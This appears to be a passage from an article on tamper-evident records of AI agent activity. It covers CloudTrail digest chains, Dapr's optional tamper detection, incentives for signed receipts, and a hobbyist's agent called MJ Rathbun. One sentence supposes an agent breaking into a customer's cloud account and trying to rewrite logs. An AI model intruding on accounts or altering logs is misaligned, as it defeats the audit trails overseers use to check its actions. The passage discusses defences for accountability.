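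Protected logs are more common outside AI agents. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, provides a chain of digests that reveals later changes to the logs. Customers have to trust Amazon, but an agent that breaks into a customer's account can't rewrite those digests undetected. Dapr, a tool for running software workflows, added tamper detection for workflow histories in June 2026, but it is off by default.

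Figuera offers three reasons why services might start issuing receipts: a law could require them, payment companies could refuse to settle transactions without them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. A legal requirement seems some way off, since the EU AI Act's logging rules don't require signatures or hash chains. Payments look more promising, because one company can impose the rule on every service whose payments it settles. Certificate Transparency spread in a similar way, after major browsers began rejecting certificates that weren't in a public log.

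None of these incentives would apply to a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator, who would have had little reason to install tools for signing the agent's records. The companies that supplied the agent's models could still sign records of calls to those models, and GitHub could sign the comments and pull requests.
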